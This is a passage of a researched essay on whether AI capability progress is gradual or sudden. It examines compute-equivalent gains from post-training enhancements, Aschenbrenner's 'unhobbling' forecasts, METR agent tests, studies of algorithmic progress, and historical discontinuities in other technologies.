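The gains from the individual steps are less certain than the total. Each change was added to the earlier ones, so their measured gains might have been different in another order. Value conditioning might have achieved less without tempering, for example. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points could also be noise, and grouping similar programs may matter more when there are many more candidates to choose from. With all six changes, a model with 300 million parameters solved 7.5% of problems, more than the billion-parameter model without them, although the larger model had taken about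 six times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues report that the smaller model also did better with 10,000, 100,000 and a million candidates.

All six changes together gave a CEG of about 6, which is useful but not dramatic, and the largest step was under four points on a single test. This result is mixed for the steady reading, which predicted that removing any one technique would leave most of the total gain in place. If the gains simply add up, removing value conditioning would leave less than a third of the total. But the total is small enough that even its most important part would hardly register as a jump in AI generally.

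Generating more programs helped much more than any of this. With all six changes in place, the 300-million-parameter model with a million candidates beat a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so a thousandfold increase in candidates had a CEG of more than 100. This required no new idea, and researchers could increase the number of candidates gradually and watch the solve rate rise. A gain of this kind can be very large and still arrive smoothly, as long as people increase the compute in stages.

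### How far to trust the estimates

Many of the figures are minimums, so the true gains could be larger. Other problems inflate the estimates, and these are probably more serious.

The first estimate for chain-of-thought prompting came from PaLM, a family of Google models. On some tests, the technique improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters would have, which gave a CEG of about 9. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so the extra parameters helped less than they should have and the technique looked better by comparison.

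In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models and eight other sets of questions, most of which involved less mathematics than the original tests. The CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of them. The eighth, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, gave no meaningful CEG because the larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used chain of thought. Chain of thought still raised the larger model's accuracy on AQuA by more than ten points. Chain of thought is the favourite example of those who argue that abilities emerge suddenly, and these results weaken it considerably. It helped a lot with arithmetic but only a little with almost everything else, so going without it for a year or two meant missing less than the arithmetic scores suggest.

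Researchers also choose their own tests. They have an incentive to try a new technique where it works, and they are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models if it is flattering. InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following instructions, has a CEG of more than 3,900 when human judges rate its answers. But OpenAI had trained it specifically to give answers that human judges prefer, and it improved little or not at all on many standard language tests.

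A high CEG can also mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on the test used, so other improvements look large by comparison. The 8-billion-parameter version of Minerva, Google's model for mathematics and science, beat a plain 540-billion-parameter model on a hard mathematics test, so its fine-tuning had a CEG of at least 67. Fitting a line to the scores instead gave an estimate of 1,700. When Minerva also wrote many answers and submitted the most common one, the same method gave 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that performance doesn't grow in a straight line.

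Even a sound estimate of compute-equivalent gain (CEG) applies only to models about the size of those tested. Many techniques help large models more than small ones, so the CEG might rise with the next model. It could also fall if the larger model already does what the technique teaches without being prompted. The researchers declined to extrapolate in either direction.

The measure is undefined when the plain model can't do the task. One group connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and run chemical experiments. No amount of extra pre-training would let a model operate a pipetting robot it isn't connected to, so *C′* does not exist. The survey gives no CEG for several scaffolds for this reason. The sudden reading predicts jumps from complete failure to success, and because the measure leaves these out, a set of moderate CEGs is not evidence against them.

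It is also unclear how gains combine. They are unlikely to multiply, because ten techniques with a CEG of 5 each would then together be worth nearly ten million times the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several techniques target the same task. For example, a calculator and a chain of thought can prevent some of the same arithmetic errors, so adding the second helps less. The highest figures in the survey come from combinations, but the researchers doubt each of those figures, and few papers report results for techniques both separately and together.

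### No dates attached

A CEG doesn't measure how quickly a gain was made. A technique that helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute has the same CEG whether it took three years or one day to develop. Davidson and colleagues made no claim about how fast such gains arrive, and listed the rate of improvement over time as a subject for future research. Converting a CEG into months of progress also requires knowing how quickly training compute grows. Aschenbrenner drew on the study the following year, but the study alone can't establish whether latent capability emerges gradually.

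The publication dates in the survey are rough evidence of steady accumulation. Of the 15 techniques in its main table, counting Minerva's two versions once, one dates from 2020, three from 2021, five from 2022 and six from 2023. They came from several companies and universities, and no single month or laboratory dominates. But part of the increase probably reflects a growing field and the ease of remembering recent papers. Counting papers also treats every technique as equally important, and the AlphaCode figures suggest that they are not.

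The way techniques followed one another better supports the steady reading. Chain-of-thought prompting came after the scratchpad, and other researchers soon improved on it by having models plan first or ask themselves follow-up questions. LATS beat several earlier agents. Marking each step of a solution improved on marking only the answer, and the CEG of about 8 from marking each step came on top of the earlier method's gain. Christiano's poor first versions are easy to find in these cases. If returns also diminish, each new technique for a given task should matter less than the one before, and jumps on that task should become rarer.

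Steady progress needs a continuing supply of new techniques, though, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of the gains might happen only once. Submitting a model's most common answer is an obvious idea, and there may not be a much better way to choose, in which case the gain would be a one-time level shift. They saw more room for improvement in tools, agents, prompting and fine-tuning data. They expected cheap enhancements to keep improving models but could not say how much improvement was left in total.

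Other findings better fit the view that abilities emerge suddenly. Some gains were large, and many people outside the leading laboratories could afford to attempt most of them, so a new one could appear almost anywhere and spread quickly. Size thresholds may matter even more. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and worked examples in the prompt did little for small models. If several techniques start working at about the same model size, a single new model could make techniques published over several years all useful within weeks. Careful testing on smaller models might give no warning, because the techniques would appear not to work on them.

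The survey also covers only published techniques, so its table would look the same if a technique with a very large gain were still undiscovered. It is evidence about the usual size of a gain, while the argument for sudden emergence is about unusually large ones. Many moderate gains make it less likely that the next will be enormous, but 15 techniques over four years are too few to rule out a gain that large once a decade.

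Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer. They advised developers to test for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available, treat the results as a minimum, and start protective measures before a model reaches the level that would worry them. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which they cite, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and a danger threshold as met once the model had passed half of the tasks.

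## The 2024 unhobbling essay, which predicted both a trend and a jump

People who expect steady accumulation and people who expect a sudden release can both cite Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in the subject. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the 165-page essay a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations, but warned that he relied on a lot of speculation and projection.

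Most of what he wrote about unhobbling is in the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, which is built around a calculation.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner added up orders of magnitude (OOMs) of growth in effective compute, counting a threefold increase as about half an OOM. He argued that models improve predictably with each OOM, so anyone who can forecast the OOMs can roughly forecast how capable models will be.

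He took his estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ a year later, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. The compute used to train leading systems had roughly tripled every year for a decade and a half, a growth rate of about 0.5 OOMs a year.

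Algorithms had improved at about the same rate. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with a wider margin of error. Because the leading companies no longer published their efficiency gains, he also looked at prices. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3, but the two cost about the same to use when each was released.

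By this count, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, or a factor of 100,000. That is more than his trend lines imply, since computing and algorithms, each growing by 0.5 OOMs a year, would add only 4 OOMs in four years. His best guess for algorithms was 2 OOMs, so reaching 5 would take 3 OOMs of extra computing, which would require a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called a cluster of that size plausible, but thought one a tenth as large very likely.

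He gave no such rate for unhobbling. He described it as the hardest category to quantify, "but no less important", and left it off his graph of effective compute. He estimated only that its gains were at least roughly as large as those from compute and from algorithms. On that estimate, the graph left out about a third of all progress.

### The unlocks before 2024

Aschenbrenner listed six kinds of unhobbling that had already happened. Some of his evidence is measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

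| Unlock | What changed | Evidence in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training on people's judgements turned a text predictor into an assistant | People preferred a small model trained this way to a plain one more than 100 times larger |
| Chain of thought | The model writes out its working | Worth more than 10 times the effective compute on mathematics and reasoning |
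| Scaffolding | Several copies of a model plan, propose and criticise | GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real software problems, and 14–23% with the scaffold of Devin, a coding agent |
| Tools | The model can browse the web and run code | No figure |
| Longer context | The text a model can take in at once grew from 2,000 tokens to over a million | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate Kalamang, a language almost absent from the internet, from a dictionary and a grammar |
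| Later post-training | OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 after its release | Competition mathematics rose from about 50% to 72%, and PhD-level science questions from about 40% to 50% |

These figures use different measures, so they can't be added together. The first two also come from favorable measures, as Davidson and colleagues' survey showed. One rests on human ratings of InstructGPT, and the other on tests that suit chain of thought.

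To measure gains on a single scale, Aschenbrenner cited results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He reported that GPT-4's base model succeeded at 5% of METR's agent tasks, the version OpenAI released succeeded at 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding had since raised the score to nearly 40%. The base model was the same throughout, so extra pre-training can't explain any of the improvement.

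The details in METR (2024) make the rise look less steady. METR assembled 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers and difficult science questions. A simple agent scored 5% (±2 points) with the base model and 30% (±6 points) with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023. METR then added tools, reworked the prompts, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

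OpenAI's post-training therefore supplied about three quarters of the gain. METR considered that contribution comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. But it is hard to call this a single unlock, because the post-training was itself a collection of changes, and about 10 of the points came between the release in March 2023 and the June update. METR tentatively concluded that making a model dramatically more capable isn't easy once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. Scaffolding can even hurt performance, as two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model.

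The measured gap could be too large, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, whose score is probably too low. METR also included some kinds of task only after checking that a GPT-4 Turbo agent sometimes succeeded at them, which favours tasks where improvement shows. But the gap could be too small, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. Its staff still expected substantial room for improvement.

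### From chatbot to colleague

In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner thought the next stage of unhobbling would turn chatbots into something like remote employees. He saw three changes that could bring this about.

One was to solve what he called the onboarding problem. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arriving, who hasn't read the company's documents, followed its internal discussions or seen its code. The employee becomes useful after about a month, and he thought a model with a very long context might absorb the same material. He wrote that this alone "would be a huge unlock". But a long context doesn't enable a model to keep learning. Around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from Second Thoughts, still suggested memory and continuous learning as missing functions, but admitted that it was getting harder to say exactly what was missing.

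He thought computer use was the most straightforward. Developers would let a model operate a computer as a person does, instead of connecting it to one tool after another. It could then join video calls, send emails and edit shared files.

The remaining change was to let models think for much longer. Aschenbrenner expected the three changes together to produce a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that could take on a large project and work alone for weeks. He thought much of the ability was already there, and that such an agent would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better".

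### An overhang of thinking time

Aschenbrenner treated each token that GPT-4 writes as a word of internal monologue, and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, or a few minutes' worth of thought, before it went astray or got stuck. At that rate, a 40-hour week of thinking would take 240,000 tokens, and several months would take millions.

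He called the difference a "test-time compute overhang". The unused stock here is ability. Anyone could already buy the tokens, and at GPT-4's original price of $60 per million, a month of continuous writing would have cost about $60, leaving aside the cost of rereading its own notes. But the model couldn't do much with them. He estimated the value of removing this limit as follows:

1. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions multiplies test-time compute by about 10,000, or 4 OOMs.
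2. In a board game, about 1.2 OOMs of extra test-time compute had the same effect as 1 OOM of extra training compute.
3. If language models behave similarly, 4 OOMs at test time are worth 4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3 OOMs of training, which he rounded down to 3.

This is very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It is also three years of progress at his combined rate of 1 OOM a year from compute and algorithms. He thought that releasing it might need only "relatively small" improvements, perhaps a little reinforcement learning to teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search among possible solutions.

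The exchange rate in the second step comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Andy Jones, who had written the 2020 post about GPT-3, trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks learned through AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program starts with random play and improves by playing against itself. Before each move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of that tree from 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, a reduction of about 1.2 OOMs.

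Jones was surprised that search compute could so easily replace training compute. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. The same reasoning could apply to a language model working on one hard problem.

The exchange rate may not hold over 4 orders of magnitude, since a range of 1 to 512 positions covers only 2.7. The trade-off also describes a family of programs of different sizes. When Jones gave any single program a bigger search, its strength rose for a while and then levelled off. Aschenbrenner was considering a single model with 10,000 times as much thinking time, which is where the levelling off would matter most.

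Built-in search gave the Hex programs another advantage over GPT-4. AlphaZero combines its network with a tree search from the start of training, and the rules of Hex determine exactly what position follows each move. A language model planning a software project can't be sure what its next step will lead to. The board-game result therefore suggests how much long thinking could help a model that can do it, but not how hard it would be to teach.

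In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. That result does not test the exchange rate between training and search.

Evidence from language models gives less support to the largest version of the estimate. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that models trained to use more test-time compute did better on every task, but the gain varied between subjects and shrank as the tasks became more complex. Projects that take a person months are almost always complex, so the last OOM may help much less than the first.

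METR's agents had shown the limit that Aschenbrenner wanted to remove. Their scores had stopped improving by the time they reached their budget of 500,000 tokens per task, which suggests that a larger budget alone would have achieved little with GPT-4. METR counted what the agents read as well as what they wrote, so its figure isn't comparable with Aschenbrenner's millions of tokens of thought.

### Whether one forecast can contain both

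In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted both steady progress and sudden jumps. He wrote that his forecast for 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". In the same chapter, he predicted "step-changes" from unhobbling, and "an insane jump in capability" if models could work for the equivalent of months.

The two predictions are partly compatible, because the straight lines are for base models and the step-changes are mostly in usefulness. A base model could improve smoothly while the products people build on it improve in steps. But Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 needed both. He conceded that if unhobbling fell short, the world might be "stuck with merely expert chatbots", which could not do an AI researcher's job.

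He might reply that unlocks form a trend too. He observed that individual algorithmic discoveries seem random but their long-run total follows a straight line. Whether the same holds for unhobbling depends on the sizes of the unlocks. If twelve unlocks worth 0.25 OOMs each arrive at random times over four years, for a total of 3 OOMs, the total after two years will usually be between about 1.1 and 1.9, near the 1.5 that a straight line would give. But if a single unlock is worth all 3 OOMs, the total after two years will be either 0 or 3, and the straight line will be off by 1.5 OOMs in either case.

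Aschenbrenner's figures are close to the case of a single large unlock. He valued longer thinking at about 3 OOMs, which is more than the 2 he expected from all improvements in algorithmic efficiency by the end of 2027 and equal to the top of his range for compute. If all other unhobbling added 1 OOM, longer thinking would account for three quarters of unhobbling and a third of all progress over the four years. A forecaster who misdated it by two years would therefore misjudge overall progress during that time.

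Even a step of this size can be hard to see in a long trend. GPT-3 took about 75 times as much compute to train as GPT-2 had a year earlier, which is nearly 2 OOMs, or almost four years of growth at the usual rate. Aschenbrenner called this an unusual overhang of compute, since OpenAI had gone from a smaller experiment to filling an entire data centre. The jump is only a small bump on a fifteen-year graph, but anyone using the trend to forecast only 2019 to 2020 would have missed most of the increase. Aschenbrenner's own forecast covered about three and a half years from publication, so a gain worth three years of progress was too large to average out.

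The trend line for base models also assumed a discovery, because developers were running out of text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, while a version of Common Crawl, a public copy of the web, held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Training on the same text repeatedly helps at first, but the benefit disappears after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner acknowledged "a very real chance" that progress would stall, but he guessed that laboratories would overcome the shortage with methods such as synthetic data and reinforcement learning, much as the Go program AlphaGo first imitated human games and then surpassed them by playing itself.

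He also suggested using reinforcement learning to unlock longer thinking. The same family of techniques could therefore both sustain the straight-line trend and cause the jump, and if it failed, both predictions could fail. His forecast thus depends more on a single advance than three separate trends would suggest. He allowed for surprises in either direction, and wrote that even simple unhobbling of test-time compute "could be a paradigm-shift" that brought AGI sooner.

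Still, a gain of 3 OOMs is a jump only if it arrives quickly. Aschenbrenner goes from minutes of thinking to months in four stages, with half an hour, half a working day and a week in between, and each stage uses ten times as many tokens as the last. If developers managed one stage a year, longer thinking would add about 0.8 OOMs a year to the existing rate of 1, making the trend much steeper without a break. If they managed all four in one year, models would gain more than three years of progress on top of the usual one. The overhang calculation estimates the size of the gain but not its speed, which people could begin to observe only when OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essay.

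He also thought unhobbling was probably finite, and that the 2020s were using up several one-time opportunities, including the move from million-dollar training runs to clusters costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion. He expected a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. In his account, the steady trend itself comes from using up temporary sources of progress, mostly increased spending and specialised hardware.

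### A sonic boom in the economy

Aschenbrenner also argued that economic value might jump even if ability did not. To use a model somewhere between a chatbot and a remote worker, a company has to change how its staff work and build software around the model. He called this tedious effort "schlep". A drop-in worker would need much less of it, because a company could bring it in like a new employee.

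Aschenbrenner wrote that if unhobbling outpaced the tedious work of adoption, the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous", and he compared this to a sonic boom. Suppose an insurer needs three years to redesign its claims department around a chatbot, but a drop-in worker goes on sale after two. The insurer will have gained almost nothing from two years of better models, and will then get the benefit of all of them at once. On his website, Aschenbrenner expected some such effect, but in the PDF version he said only that it might happen.

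This differs from the AI Impacts argument that a technical jump should be smaller when measured in value for money. In the sonic-boom argument, the effort needed to adopt AI delays the benefits of ordinary progress and then falls sharply, so a steady technical trend could produce a sudden economic jump.

The argument is weak where it assumes that AI workers will be "drop-in". A human employee has legal responsibility, a reputation to protect and some sense of when to ask for help. A company would have to build substitutes for these before it let an agent approve insurance claims, and drop-in workers are supposed to make that kind of slow work unnecessary. Software companies might need less of it than hospitals, and Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation and social choices could slow adoption in medicine and law. AI revenue was already behind his schedule by early 2026. *How did Leopold do*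 (2026), a review written largely by Anthropic's model Claude, called this his clearest miss. It put revenue at a yearly rate of at most $60 billion in March, compared with the $100 billion he had predicted by the middle of the year.

### Units, sketches and a stubborn gap

Critics complained that unhobbling, unlike training compute, has no units, so describing an improvement as an OOM (a tenfold increase) of unhobbling is a judgement about what a better-equipped model is worth. The best reply is that compute-equivalent gain supplies a unit, which people have begun to use for forecasting. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a project connected with SaferAI, tries to estimate how much such techniques contribute over time, although the researchers admit that this involves a good deal of guesswork. The reply works better for chain of thought than for computer use, because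 the measure is undefined for tasks that a plain model can't do at all, including many of a remote worker's tasks.

Critics made a similar complaint about the graphs, that smooth curves make a guess look like a measurement. In his defense, Aschenbrenner labeled the graph that combines compute, algorithms and unhobbling a "rough illustration", and the compute estimates came from published sources. But readers may remember only a single rising curve, and no data support the shape of the unhobbling part.

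Critics suspected that no evidence could count against his comparison of GPT-4 to a "smart high-schooler", because he could attribute any failure at something a good student could do to hobbling. Tests like METR's partly answer this objection by holding the base model fixed, changing the training or the tools, and measuring the difference. If the score doesn't change, that is evidence against the claim of hidden ability. But these tests can confirm a hidden ability only after somebody has found how to unlock it, and a failed attempt may mean only that the researchers tried the wrong thing.

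The strongest objection in 2024 was practical. Long contexts had already arrived and had helped less than some users expected, because models still lost track of what they were doing. Early agents such as Devin did not work very well. On this view, saying that models should think for longer and stay on course only restated the problem. Aschenbrenner partly conceded the point in a footnote. He said that because the internet contains very few complete records of a person's thoughts over a month of work, long projects would require "a new kind of training", which sounds like more than a small fix.

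After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, one of these sceptics changed position on reasoning. The sceptic wrote that extra test-time compute did seem to improve it, and that Aschenbrenner had apparently known more than he could say. Aschenbrenner had described his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

The practical objection also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to argue for gradual progress. If long contexts and computer access were of little use until models could keep track of a long task, then the effects of the three changes would be more like factors that multiply than gains that add. Aschenbrenner expected something similar for computer use, which he thought would go "hand-in-hand" with longer thinking. In that case, a disappointing year for agents was weak evidence of a small overhang,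 because a large one held back by a single missing skill would have looked much the same.

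## Whether a few large gains or many small ones did the work

Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the normal pace of progress. Aschenbrenner's trend lines for compute and algorithms add up to one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute a year. At that pace, an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 equals 0.7 OOMs, or about 8 months of progress. A 20-fold gain equals about 16 months, and a 1,000-fold gain three years.

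A 1,000-fold gain is a jump if it comes with one release. If developers achieve it at an even rate over three years, the pace doubles but no single release stands out.

On this scale, single gains of about fivefold are consistent with the steady reading. The sudden reading requires at least one gain of tenfold or more that helps with a broad range of tasks. Several of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed produced gains of more than tenfold, but mostly on tests suited to those enhancements.

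These figures all shrink if the normal pace is faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data now cut the training compute needed for a given ability about tenfold each year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows by 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, and a 20-fold gain equals only about 10 months of progress.

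### One large discovery and many small ones

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast pre-training had improved over about a decade. They took 231 models with known scores for predicting text and fitted a formula relating each model's error to its size, training data and publication date. The compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, although the true figure could be between 4.5 and 14.3 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

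The formula assumes that algorithms improve exponentially, so the smoothness of the trend is partly built in. Ho and colleagues tested for a lasting change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, showed a pronounced speed-up, and they did not consider it strong evidence. They estimated that the transformer was worth a 7-fold gain in compute, with a range from 3 to 46, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the rate they had measured. At 1 OOM a year, a rate that also includes growth in computing, the same gain is worth about 10 months.

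In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which discoveries made up the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, including changes to how the network tracks word order and how it adjusts its parameters during training. Most of the improvements were worth less than twofold, or under four months of progress at 1 OOM a year. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

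They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy score and about 29 times as much to reach a harder one. On the fitted curves, the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. When a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must therefore increase about 24-fold to match the improvement, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4.

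Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023. They also estimated the benefit of Chinchilla scaling, a rule DeepMind published in 2022 for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. The earlier rule had favoured model size too heavily, which wasted more compute as models grew. The last column of the table converts their results at a rate of 1 OOM a year.

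| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 31 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 7 |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 5 |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 42 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. This contradicts a simple version of the view that gains come steadily, in which most of the gain would remain if any one technique were removed. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress looks more punctuated than smooth, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design.

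Only part of the 352-fold gain arrived in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage at that year's compute levels was about 77-fold. That is worth 23 months, enough to count as a jump, but their comparison overstates the 2017 transformer's advantage because it compares a modern transformer, with several later refinements, to a plain LSTM. The rest of the advantage came as companies trained larger models. The transformer, the largest discovery in the record, therefore probably brought both a level shift and a slope change, and the speed at which people could build computers limited how fast much of its value arrived.

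These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and Epoch AI objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them "heroically" across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured results fixed at the lower end of the range, the total ran from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling still made up most of it in every case. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also have narrowed their gap with transformers.

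If the finding holds, a smooth trend in efficiency is weaker evidence of steady discovery than it appears, because growing budgets can make one old discovery look like years of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger modern transformers that all use the same methods. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

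A burst of new ideas could also achieve only so much at once, since ideas that need more compute must wait for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the measurements but suggests that companies' scaling up may have led researchers to develop algorithms that work well at large scale. If budgets had stayed flat, researchers might have found methods that worked better with the computers they had.

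Scale dependence also makes small tests less useful as a warning. A laboratory could discard a valuable change because it looked modest or even harmful in a small experiment.

### Data, and what happens when gains combine

Most of these experiments held the training text constant, which leaves out a large part of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better text with the gains from better recipes for building and training models. They chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on all 49 combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

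Better training text came from many pieces of work, including larger scrapes of the web, removal of duplicates, and filters trained to pick pages that help a model. This progress looks more like an accumulation of small gains than the transformer does. However, Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Their largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Most of their datasets were also selected from the same copy of the web, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

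The experiment also bears on whether gains multiply, which Davidson and colleagues left open. If they did, the two improvements together would have produced a gain of about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, roughly a third of that product. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall in their small models, where the individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

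The case for sudden emergence depends on improvements being worth more together than apart. If that had been true of these improvements, their combined gain would have been larger than the product of their individual gains. It was smaller, because they overlapped. But the evidence covers only small-scale pre-training and techniques that people adopted because each one already worked, so it would probably miss a technique that is useless until another arrives.

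Recent gains in network design are often small. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), an addition called Canon layers let a model with 8 billion parameters reach the same score on a broad test of knowledge and problem solving with about 30% less training text. That is a CEG of about 1.4, or just under two months of progress. Researchers report gains of this size for many methods, but the paper notes that the gains often shrink once they tune the ordinary model properly. If such gains multiplied perfectly, six or seven would equal one OOM, and the combination experiments suggest that it would take more.

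These studies support the view that most individual techniques bring steady gains, but not that total progress is steady. The typical gain is equivalent to weeks or a few months of progress. A single design change may contribute more than all the others in its period combined, and a decade with only one such change is too short to show how often they occur. The data also end before the release of reasoning models began in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a faster trend after that point.

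### Jumps in other technologies

AI's own history has few large changes, so AI Impacts looked for precedents elsewhere. Its researchers started with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, including some the public suggested for a bounty. They then found historical data for 38 related trends, from the length of bridges to deaths from syphilis. Because they selected for likely jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

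*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends studied contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress, so most progress came in other ways, even though the sample was chosen to favour jumps.

Jumps were also more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship. These features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend equal to at least ten years of earlier progress, counting unclear cases, compared with 0.7 for other measures. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun shot a shell about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Perhaps nobody had earlier wanted a gun that gave up so much for range. Christiano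 would expect jumps in neglected measures like this one, although Grace had not yet tested whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a better parallel for latent capability. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. But planes couldn't fly far enough, so although they got faster for sixteen years, the record for crossing the Atlantic didn't change as a result. When a plane had enough range, in 1919, it crossed about four times faster than the fastest liner, a jump equal to about 350 years of progress at the earlier trend.

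Planes had become faster before they had the range to cross the Atlantic, much as an AI's ability grows before it gains a missing skill on the sudden reading. But anyone who followed planes in general, and not just Atlantic crossings, could have predicted much of the jump in speed. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. A missile has to travel extremely fast to coast across an ocean, so people who watched rockets improve could have predicted that the first one to succeed would break the speed record by a wide margin.

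The survey counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. If AI improves by one order of magnitude a year, a jump would have to be ten-billion-fold to count, so the same method could miss smaller jumps that matter. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and Grace described their progress as very smooth. But the best program of 2008 was about four years ahead of the trend.

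Jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress, which may be a more useful result. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds for AI, a large unlock would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

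In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs for a trend that had stopped because of an outside event, such as a war or a ban, and had then caught up rapidly. None was a good match. The closest was the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once people put jet engines in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again.

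The search was meant to test whether AI development would catch up rapidly after a pause, and its results are evidence against that. They are much weaker evidence about abilities hidden in a trained model, which can build up without any pause.

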